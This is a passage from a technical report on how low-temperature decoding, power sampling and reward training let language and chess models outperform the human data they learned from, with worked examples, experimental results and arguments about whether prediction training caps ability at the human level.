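The published formula makes the probabilities more uniform even at a temperature of 0.5. But it has the same limit as the ordinary formula as the temperature approaches zero, and the propositions about low temperature depend only on that limit. For the chess experiments, Zhang and colleagues describe temperature 1 as the original distribution, which is true only of the ordinary formula.

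Proposition 3 is about a single expert who makes random mistakes. The expert picks at random from all the possible moves with probability ρ, and otherwise picks the best one. Suppose there are ten possible moves and ρ is 0.9. The best move has a probability of 19% (10% from knowledge and 9% from luck), and each of the other nine has 9%. The expert is wrong about four times out of five, but the best move is still the most likely one. A model trained on the expert's games plays it 19% of the time at temperature 1, 33% at temperature 0.5, 99.5% at temperature 0.1 and always under greedy decoding. The 60% example in "What the loss is made of" works the same way.

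Proposition 4 is about experts who are each good at something different. Suppose five specialists answer questions with ten possible answers. Each is always right in one field, which makes up a fifth of the test, and guesses at random in the other four, so each gets 28% of the answers right. On any question, the right answer has a probability of 28%, with 20 percentage points coming from the specialist who knows it and 8 from the other four guessing. Each wrong answer has a probability of 8%. Plain sampling again does no better than the specialists, while greedy decoding gets every question right. Greedy decoding can beat every specialist only if the test covers at least two of the fields, because otherwise one specialist already has a perfect score.

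One expert can outvote four ignorant authors here only because the four scatter their votes among different wrong answers. If they still gave the right answer 10% of the time but gave the same wrong answer more than 35% of the time, that wrong answer would win.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote on invented facts, which the network could not have learned elsewhere. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on 10 million samples of the experts' writing, then had it complete the facts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, greedy decoding gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

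The number of experts matters in this experiment because each one repeats the same false belief every time, unlike the careless expert in Proposition 3. More text from one such expert only repeats the same mistakes. If three experts each know 20% of the facts and never share a false belief, a vote with random tie-breaking is right only 23% of the time, because usually at most one of them knows the answer and the vote is a three-way tie.

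### Chess models that outplay their data

Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter networks, called ChessFormer, on games that people played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. One version learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those rated up to 1,300 and a third from those rated up to 1,500. All three limits are below the average Lichess rating of 1,525 reported in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), and only 5% of players in that paper were rated below 1,000.

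A ChessFormer predicts the text of a chess game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. It isn't given a board or the rules. The training text includes each game's moves and result but not the players' ratings.

To rate the models, the researchers had them play Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, at three weakened settings. They had estimated these settings' ratings at 1,552, 1,842 and 2,142 from several hundred games against programs that imitate human players. Each model played 100 games against each setting. If it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

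The temperatures ranged from 0.001, which is almost greedy, to 1.5. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. They exceeded the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as Propositions 1 and 2 predict. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed the best players in its data at any temperature.

The gain for the weakest dataset is large. By the standard formula for chess ratings, a player rated 1,450 (one of the researchers' figures for this model) should score about 93% against a player rated 1,000. The estimate of 1,450 depends mostly on the games against Stockfish's weakest setting, because the same formula gives such a player about 36 points from 100 games against that setting, but only 9 against the middle one and 2 against the strongest. Stockfish's mistakes at a weak setting may also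 differ from people's, and human ratings include games lost by running out of time.

The experiment also doesn't match the theory exactly, because temperature acts on characters rather than whole moves. Suppose players choose the pawn move e4 45% of the time and a knight move the other 55%, split into 21% for Nf3, 19% for Nc3 and 15% for Nd2. Greedy decoding picks N as the likelier first character and then plays Nf3, although players choose e4 more than twice as often. Ordinary temperature has the same problem in longer texts, because it adjusts each choice without accounting for what follows.

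The theory also assumes that all the experts have faced the same contexts. But nearly every chess position after about 15 moves is new, so the data usually has no earlier moves from that position to count as votes. The network has to estimate what players would do from what they did in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues support this by showing that its internal representations group similar openings together and place games that are already decided in a separate area.

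### A few positions that decide games

A weak player may play sensibly for a long time and then lose a queen in one move. If different players make mistakes at different moments, the vote should matter most at those moments. To check this, the researchers took 100 games against the weakest Stockfish in which the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 chose its moves at temperature 0.001. At each of the model's turns, they drew 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

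| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Gain over temperature 1 (percentage points) | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 0 | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 1.0 | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 2.2 | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain of 2.2 percentage points per move adds up over a game, in which the model made about 38 moves. In many positions the temperature made little difference, but in some it raised the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement comes from relatively few positions.

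Even at the lowest temperature, the model played Stockfish's first choice less than 30% of the time, so in most positions it didn't find the best move. It still beat the players it learned from because it avoided enough of their worst moves. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that the model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Does the strongest dataset lack variety?

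The researchers think the third model failed because its data lacked variety. In their view, a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500 player doesn't play like a 2,000 player who does the same. Taking the vote therefore raises the level of play to about 1,500 for the first group but doesn't improve it for the second.

To measure variety, they sampled a million games from each dataset and found roughly 3,000 positions that each came up more than 100 times. For each position, they calculated the entropy of the players' moves and divided it by the logarithm of the number of legal moves, which gives 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average was highest among players rated up to 1,000 and lowest among those rated up to 1,500. Later models show a similar pattern. *UniMaia* (2026) reports that human moves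 become easier to predict as both players' ratings rise, and *Maia-2* (2024) reports that good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, which it describes as more random.

This supports the account only in part. Positions that come up 100 times are mostly in openings and endings, while many games are decided in between. Entropy also includes variety among good moves, whereas the vote helps only by removing mistakes. With only three datasets, and variety falling as strength rises across them, it is hard to tell which of the two is responsible. None of the three models rose clearly above 1,500, but that could also be because a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get much further whatever its data.

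### Maia

Maia, a better-known family of chess models, lets us compare the effect over a wider range of skill. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's project trained nine networks, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Each network takes the board and the last few moves as input, doesn't look ahead, and always plays the move it gives the highest probability. In effect, it plays the move that would win a vote among players of similar skill.

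Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version played above the band it had learned from. They compared playing the lowest version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players who average out their individual mistakes. Later Lichess ratings are consistent with this for the lower bands but not for the highest. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the lowest version a rating of 1,487 in blitz, where players have a few minutes each, and its Lichess profile has shown 1,582 in slower, classical games. The middle version's Lichess profile has shown 1,662 in rapid games. The highest version had a Lichess blitz rating of 1,644 in June 2024 and 1,686 in April 2026.

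| Players in the training games | Format | Maia's rating | Difference from the middle of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100–1199 | Blitz | 1,487 | +337 |
| 1100–1199 | Classical | 1,582 | +432 |
| 1500–1599 | Rapid | 1,662 | +112 |
| 1900–1999 | Blitz | 1,644 and 1,686 | −306 and −264 |

The formats have separate ratings, and people who choose to play a bot aren't typical opponents. They can also look for a winning line and repeat it against a program that always answers the same way. Still, the difference between the lowest and highest versions in blitz is too large for these details to explain. Training on players rated 800 points higher raised the program's rating by only about 200 points.

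Part of the reason is that strong and weak players often favour the same move. The lowest and highest versions of Maia chose the same move in 65% of test positions, so the vote of weak players is already fairly close to the vote of strong ones. The other part is that strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that doesn't do this can't always find the same moves. The second problem is excess loss, which the theory assumes is zero.

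Allie, a later chess model with 355 million parameters, shows both effects. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained it on 91 million games, each preceded by the two players' ratings, so that it could imitate players of any strength (*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024). In games against people, they set it to match the opponent's rating and sampled its moves at temperature 1. Against players rated 1,100, it performed like a player rated 1,134, which is close to the average that Proposition 1 predicts. The Maia versions, which take the likeliest move, performed like a player rated 1,251 against the same group, though they are different networks from Allie.

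Against players rated about 2,500, Allie performed at 2,136 when it sampled at temperature 1. A greedy version, which always chose the most likely move and was set to imitate a 2,500-rated player, performed at 2,260. That was about 120 points better but still well below the players it was imitating. Allie matched them only when it also looked ahead, spending more time on positions where people think for longer, which raised its performance to 2,528.

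Predicting players better doesn't by itself solve this. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026; a different system from ChessFormer) presents a new Maia that predicts the player's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the original versions on the same test. By Proposition 1, even a perfect version sampled at temperature 1 would only equal the players it imitates. The same network design also added more than 100 rating points to Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, but Leela learned from games it had played against itself.

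### When the vote is wrong

Maia also shows that some human mistakes are shared. When a player made a terrible mistake, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicted that exact move more than 25% of the time (CSSLab, 2020). Random blunders would not be this predictable, and CSSLab, the Toronto group that runs the project, had thought it possible that human play was a mixture of good moves and random blunders. Maia plays the move it predicts, so it would have repeated the mistakes it predicted. In the other positions the vote favoured a different move from the one the player made, and Maia would have played that instead.

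A temperature below 1 makes a shared error more common. Suppose 50% of writers make the same error, 30% choose correctly, and 10% make each of two other errors. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities to 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.36. The shared error rises to 69% and the correct choice falls to 25%. Greedy decoding would produce the shared error every time.

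Whether a slightly lower temperature helps depends on how predictable the right choice is compared with the average. Write β for 1/τ, so that the adjusted probability of a choice is p^β divided by the sum of all such terms. At β = 1, the rate at which the logarithm of this probability changes with β is

log p − Σ p log p = entropy − surprise

where the surprise is that of the choice in question. Lowering the temperature a little therefore makes a choice more common only if its surprise is below the entropy. In this example, the right choice has a surprise of 1.204 nats and the entropy is 1.168, so even the smallest reduction in temperature does harm.

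A shared error doesn't always have this effect immediately. Suppose 35% of writers make the same error, 30% are right, and the remaining 35% are split evenly among seven other errors. The table gives the share of correct choices in both cases.

| Temperature | Shared error 50%, two others 10% each | Shared error 35%, seven others 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 35% |
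| 0.1 | 0.6% | 18% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, a moderate temperature helps because it removes the seven rare errors first, and part of their probability goes to the right choice. At lower temperatures, nearly all the probability goes to the most common error. A developer who saw accuracy improve at 0.5 and kept lowering the temperature would end up with a model that is almost always wrong.

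Favouring likely choices can also fail when most writers choose well. If 60% of writers divide evenly among six good options, each option gets 10%. If the other 40% all make the same mistake, greedy decoding picks the mistake. Sampling at temperature 0.5 lowers the share of good choices from 60% to 27%.

So favouring likely choices reliably finds the best one only if errors are scattered enough for the best choice to be the most common. As the chess results show, a model can beat its authors without meeting this condition everywhere. It only needs to gain more where the most common choice is best than it loses elsewhere, and by enough to pass the best author. But in every case, the quality of the whole must also come from choices that one can judge separately. A chess position contains nearly everything that matters for the next move, regardless of whose habits produced it, so a program can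 play a good game by taking the best move in each position.

### How far prose meets these conditions

Spelling, subject-verb agreement and simple arithmetic meet the conditions well. Most writers get each case right, and correcting one sentence rarely makes another wrong. As in the earlier example of "There are", a model that favours likely tokens can make fewer mistakes than any author in its training data.

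Facts are harder to get right this way. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so their errors don't cancel out. The vote also counts texts, not people, so a false story that one news agency supplies to a thousand websites can outvote a dozen careful articles that each correct it in different words.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower temperatures on language with SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about passages from Wikipedia. They compared answers from several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, to reference answers. Lower temperatures improved the scores. The vote should work on this kind of task because the passage supplies the information and the answer is short. The test had no human scores for comparison, so it shows that low temperature reduces errors in language but not that any model beat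 the people who wrote its training data.

Larger choices in prose often don't meet the conditions at all. The most common comparison for a pale face is probably "white as a sheet", and its familiarity makes it a poor choice for a novelist. The quality of a passage may also depend on how its parts fit together. In a detective story, a muddy boot in the first chapter may point most naturally to the gardener, and a changed will in the fifth to the niece. Even if each clue is the one most writers would choose at that point, the story could end without a culprit who fits them all.

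## Sharpening and reward training in language models

Favouring likely tokens also helps language models on problems with definite answers. Karan and Du (2025) report in *Reasoning with Sampling* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics base model from Alibaba, solves 49.6% of a set of competition problems by plain sampling and 69.0% at a temperature of 0.25. They looked for a larger gain by sharpening whole answers instead of single tokens. Nobody has scored the people who wrote the training text on these problems, so the comparison is with plain sampling, which stands for the average author in the chess theory.

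### Sharpening a whole answer

Let p(y) be the model's probability for a complete text y. The power distribution gives that text the probability

p(y)^α / Z

where α is a number above one and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the temperature on whole texts from "Why a better predictor can be a worse writer", with α equal to 1/temperature. Unlike ordinary temperature, it takes account of where each token leads.

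Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary model working out 2 + 2. It begins with a guess 60% of the time and with a plan 40% of the time. Guessing gives the right answer 55% of the time, and planning 95%.

| Answer | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
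| Plan, then 5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| Right in total | 71% | 74% | 86% |

Guessing is the more likely first step, at 60% against 40% for planning, only because it has two fairly likely endings whose probabilities add up. Each of those endings is less likely than the best planned answer. Lowering the temperature makes guessing more common because it sharpens the probabilities of the first step, while the power distribution makes planning more common because it sharpens the probabilities of complete answers.

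Ji and colleagues show that, under the power distribution, a candidate w for the next token has a weight of

p(w)^α × Σ p(ending | w)^α

where the sum runs over every possible ending. The first factor is ordinary temperature. The second is close to one if w leads to a single, nearly certain ending, and small if many endings share the probability. In the example, the first factor favours guessing by 0.130 to 0.026, but the second favours planning by 0.815 to 0.133, which is enough to reverse the order.

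In a calculation, a first step that doesn't narrow down what comes next is probably a bad one, so this preference should help. It is less suited to stories, as the earlier example with 100 good sequels showed.

### Rewriting drafts

No program can add up all the endings of a real text. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so that Z cancels out. It works like this:

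1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program compares the two drafts by calculating

   A = [p(new) / p(old)]^4 × q(new → old) / q(old → new)

   where q is the probability that rewriting turns one draft into the other. It keeps the new draft if A is at least one, and otherwise keeps it with probability A.
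4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The factor with q corrects for the model proposing some drafts more often than others. If the model always rewrote the entire text by plain sampling, A would simplify to [p(new) / p(old)]^3. A program holding "guess 5" would then always accept "plan, then 4". If it held "plan, then 4" and the model proposed "guess 4", it would switch only 65% of the time. After enough rounds, each answer comes up as often as it would under the power distribution.

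The procedure uses no correct answers. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the better ones more likely. They ran GRPO on mathematics problems with known answers. Besides Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they tested the general base model Qwen2.5-7B and Microsoft's small instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks with automatic tests, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

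| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| | Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
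| | GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Plain sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| | GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH500, ordinary temperature sampling accounts for 60% to 80% of the gain over plain sampling. Power sampling adds another three to eight points, which brings the two Qwen models within four points of GRPO. Power sampling beats GRPO on HumanEval, but the GRPO models had been trained only on mathematics. The widest margin, 59.8 points for Phi, is partly due to GRPO making the model worse at programming.

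Power sampling takes a lot of compute because each round rewrites, on average, half of the text so far. With N rounds per block, T tokens in the answer and B tokens in a block, the model generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as usual. This multiplier is 8.8 for the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, and it grows with the length of the answer, reaching 40 at 3,072 tokens.

Ji and colleagues found a faster method, which takes the eight most likely candidates at each step, has the model write eight continuations of each, and uses those to estimate the sum over endings. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it cut the time per MATH500 problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes and scored 75.8%. A majority vote over the final answers of 16 drafts scored 78.9%, higher than both samplers.

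### What the samplers actually do

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these programs never get close to the power distribution. When Karan and Du's sampler rewrites a block, the log probability of the text often changes by tens of nats. Suppose the model rewrites by plain sampling and produces a draft 20 nats less probable than the old one. The sampler would keep the new draft about once in 500 million times for α = 2 and far less often for α = 4, so in practice it rejects the draft either way. It mostly keeps the more probable draft, and α has little effect. In runs of 400 rounds with a high α, the sampler tended to get stuck on one likely text.

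The methods that need less computation have related problems. Ji and colleagues use an estimate that averages over several continuations, but the continuations' probabilities differ so much that the most likely one determines nearly all of the average. Another method, Power-SMC, writes many drafts in parallel and repeatedly replaces low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 drafts. Within 64 tokens, the weights were so uneven that the effective number of drafts was about eight, and the final drafts had only six distinct beginnings.

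If the samplers work by finding likely texts, a simpler search should do nearly as well. Talwar and colleagues had the model write 16 drafts at temperature 0.25 and kept the one with the highest average log probability per token. In a second version, they also kept only the four most likely partial drafts every 64 tokens and copied them to make 16 again. The table gives the MATH500 scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
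|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Likeliest of 16 finished drafts | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Selection every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Model trained towards the power distribution | Failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Choosing among finished drafts produced about half of Power-SMC's gain over ordinary temperature sampling for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi, and all of it for the instruction-tuned Qwen. Selecting during writing produced at least 80% of the gain for every model. On GPQA, Power-SMC gained little, staying within 1.5 points of ordinary temperature sampling, and selecting during writing lowered the scores.

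This experiment didn't include Karan and Du's own sampler, but Tomihari and Sato (2026) tested it in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampler solved 71.4% of the MATH500 problems. Choosing the most likely of four ordinary drafts at temperature 0.25 solved 75.6% and used less than half as many tokens.

Ji and colleagues, however, found that the most likely of 32 drafts was right only 68.4% of the time, slightly less often than a single draft at temperature 0.25. How the drafts were scored may explain part of the disagreement. Total log probability favours short answers, and when Talwar and colleagues ranked drafts by the total instead of the average, the score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.2% to 62.6%.

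*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support to the critique. Its sampler rewrites only around tokens where the model was uncertain. On HumanEval, 56.7% of the blocks had no such token, which resembles the chess finding that relatively few positions decide the game. A version that could also revise earlier blocks produced likelier texts than the standard sampler, so it strayed from the target. It still scored higher than the restricted version on mathematics and science.

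To find out whether the power distribution is a good target, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it. The trained models came much closer to it than the samplers do. The instruction-tuned Qwen had the best score of any method on both MATH500 and GPQA. On GPQA, its score rose from 35.1% at temperature 0.25 to 41.0%. But Phi did worse after this training than with Power-SMC, and Qwen2.5-7B began giving very short answers, for the same reason that translation models often gave an empty output the highest probability. The samplers avoid this failure because they don't reach the power distribution.

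### Rewards as a standard of quality

Reward training uses a score r(y) from outside the base model, such as a checking program's verdict or a reward model's score. Training then looks for the distribution q that maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β × Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is a penalty for leaving the base model p, and β sets its strength. (Some methods leave the penalty out.) The best possible q is

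p*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

which is the formula for preference tuning from "How judged quality changes with probability". To see why it is the best, solve it for r(y) and put the result into the expression above, which becomes

β log Z − β × Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p*(y)]

The remaining sum is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p*.

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1/3, that is a factor of about 20, which raises a 10% chance of being right to 69%.

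The power distribution is the special case in which the reward is the model's own log probability. Then exp(r/β) equals p^(1/β), and the optimum is p raised to the power α = 1 + 1/β. Talwar and colleagues trained their models with a reward of this kind, which gives α = 4 when β = 1/3.

The shared error from the chess section shows how much the choice of reward matters. Half of the writers make the error, and 30% give the right answer. With the same base model and the same penalty (β = 1/3), rewarding likely answers lowers the share of right answers to 11%, as a temperature of 0.25 did, while rewarding correct answers raises it to 90%. The results differ because a checker's verdicts show that the most common answer is wrong, which can't be learned from the loss.

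Tomihari and Sato give a general condition for when sharpening helps without a checker. The average quality of the answers changes with α at a rate equal to

covariance of r(y) and log p(y)

calculated over answers from the power distribution, with r as the measure of quality. Raising α therefore improves the answers as long as better answers tend to be likelier. As a control, they applied the sampler to a network with random weights. It found texts that the network considered more likely, but none of them solved a problem.

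Even so, a rise in scores after reward training doesn't prove that the model learned from the checker's verdicts. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate a power sampler, without showing it any correct answers. It scored higher than a version trained with GRPO, by 3.8 points on MATH500, 4.0 on school mathematics and 5.4 on AIME, a difficult competition. The comparison covers one GRPO program and one training budget, and a difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The researchers also warn that this model improves under many kinds of training, including training with rewards unrelated to correctness.

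GRPO was at a disadvantage partly because it learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If a model has a one in a million chance of solving a problem, all 16 answers in a group will almost always be wrong. The formula for p* would still raise the probability of the right answer, but training can't reward that answer if the model never writes it.

### New ability or more reliable use of old ability?

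To find out whether reward training teaches a model anything new, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. They used it to compare base models with versions trained on checked answers, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. (For the last two, the starting models had already had some post-training.)

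With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. One of the stronger trained models was nearly 30% ahead with one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts increased.

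Two problems are enough to show how the order can reverse:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average with 1 attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average with 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that each model had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck, so the base models' successes there are further evidence that they can solve hard problems without guessing. The researchers conclude that the training they studied makes existing solutions more frequent and doesn't add new ones.

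The formula for reward training can't explain why the trained models solved fewer problems when given many attempts. Under p*, the odds of a right answer go up for every problem the base model can solve at all, so pass@k should rise for every k. The loss of coverage must come from differences between real training and this ideal. One likely cause, which Tomihari and Sato take from earlier research, is that GRPO mainly reinforces solutions that were already probable. Ji and colleagues measured the resulting loss of variety in eight answers to each of 100 problems. After GRPO, 83% of the answers were duplicates, compared with 58% for the base model at temperature 0.25.

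Other researchers have also reported gains when models are given many attempts. Tomihari and Sato cite ProRL, a 2025 experiment by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, in which longer reinforcement learning produced models that could beat their base models by this measure. This is direct evidence against a general limit, but it doesn't establish how often longer training has that effect.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with both 1 and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to strengthen what the model has learned. These gains are compatible with the original finding because the teacher supplies new reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new reasoning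 patterns by imitating a stronger one.

A rise in pass@k doesn't prove new ability either. Talwar and colleagues found that training towards a mildly sharpened distribution (α = 1.5) improved the instruction-tuned Qwen's score over many attempts, even though the only reward was the base model's log probability. The mild sharpening made some rare solutions common enough to appear among those attempts.

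Much of the dispute is about what counts as ability. Because the softmax never outputs zero, a base model gives some probability to every proof that fits within its length limit, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They therefore consider only practical numbers of attempts. A solution that turns up once in 100 attempts is useful to someone with a reliable checker, but nearly useless to someone who has to trust the first answer. Reward training can help the second person without adding a new solution, by making the existing one likely to appear on the first attempt.

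### Coverage

If selection or reward training will follow, the base model doesn't need to write well. It needs to give good answers enough probability that they turn up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this by drawing answers from the true distribution and counting how often

true probability / model's probability ≥ N

This report uses "missed share" for the share of human answers that the model gives at most 1/N as often as people do. Chen and colleagues proved that a program that draws about N answers from the model and picks the best with a reliable checker does well if the missed share is small, and can fail if it is large. For reinforcement learning, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

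The excess loss on whole answers is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so a model can have a lower excess loss but a larger missed share, which is what matters for selection. The model from "Why a better predictor can be a worse writer" that produces noise in 99 of every 100 documents makes every human document at most 100 times too rare. Its excess loss is up to 4.6 nats per document, and its missed share for N = 1,000 is zero. A second model is almost exact but makes one tenth of human answers a billion times too rare. Its excess loss is about 2.0 nats, and its missed share is 10%. The second model has a better loss and writes far better on its own, but the noisy model is the safer choice when a good checker can select from 1,000 drafts.

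A low enough loss does guarantee coverage. If D is the excess loss on a whole answer, then

missed share ≤ D / (log N − 1)

But D grows with the length of the answer. At the refitted estimate for Chinchilla of 0.16 nats per token, a 500-token answer has an excess loss of 80 nats. To guarantee a missed share below 10%, N would have to be e^801, which is impractical.

The guarantee is so weak because it allows for the worst case, and Chen and colleagues argue that prediction training usually does much better. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of a kind that doesn't appear in the training data. A model that sets its probabilities by counting the answers in that data gives this kind a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but its missed share is only 0.1%. Chen and colleagues proved that the missed share can shrink faster than the excess loss as the training data grows, without getting worse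 for longer answers. The proof assumes, among other things, that some setting of the model can match the true distribution exactly.

They tested this by training networks on a graph-reasoning task. The excess loss grew in proportion to the length of the answers, while the missed share didn't. During training, the excess loss kept falling even when coverage got worse, as it sometimes did. For large N, coverage predicted success in N attempts better than excess loss did, and the network with the lowest excess loss was not the best one. The task was artificial, and the researchers knew the true probabilities. For ordinary text, nobody can calculate the missed share directly, so developers would have to rely on substitutes.

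Good coverage of human answers also helps only if good answers are common enough among them. The careless writers in "What the loss is made of" produce a flawless passage about once in 27,000 attempts. An exact model of those writers would cover everything they might write, but it would need about 82,000 drafts for a 95% chance of producing a flawless passage, and an editor would still have to recognise it.

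## Does training on prediction limit a model to the human average?

Selection and reward training both start from a base model, which has learned only to predict what people write. It is tempting to conclude that such a model can at best equal its authors, and will usually match only the average one. That conclusion runs together four claims:

1. The task has a limit. Predicting text takes no more ability than writing it, so even a perfect predictor would need only human ability.
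2. Learning has a limit. Whatever perfect prediction would take, a real network stops improving at about the human level.
3. The output has a limit. Whatever the network has learned, the text it writes is only as good as its authors' text.
4. Later training has a limit. Even with rewards, a system that began as a predictor can't get far beyond the people it learned from.

People also disagree about how high the limit is. It could be the ability of the average author, the ability of the best author, or the combined knowledge of all the authors, which is far more than any one person knows.

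### The case for a limit

The simplest argument for such a limit is Proposition 1 from the chess section. When an exact model is sampled at temperature 1, its average reward equals that of the people who wrote its training text, however much of that text it learns from.

Another argument is about information. A base model's only contact with the world is through text, and the text depends on what its authors saw, heard and worked out. Information theory expresses this as an inequality:

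I(world; model) ≤ I(world; text) ≤ I(world; authors' observations)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a coin lies under a cup and a thousand people write about it without looking. A model trained on their writing can predict which side is up correctly only half the time, and more text or a larger network won't help. If one of the people peeks, the model can learn what that person saw, but nothing more about the coin.

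*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known recent statement of the case. David Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but write that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. They argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data.

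Silver and Sutton support this with a thought experiment about history. A program that had learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got from each way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas against the world. They write that a program that can't do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

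Sutton said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, they also have no standard of truth. A reinforcement learning system can check whether an action earned a reward, but a model that continues a conversation never gets feedback on whether its reply was right.

The information argument is correct, but the limit it sets is far above the average author. Within that limit, a model could use everything that all the authors observed, including things none of them understood. For example, if a thousand patients each mention starting a new drug and later mention a rash, their posts together contain evidence that the drug causes rashes, even if no patient knows this.

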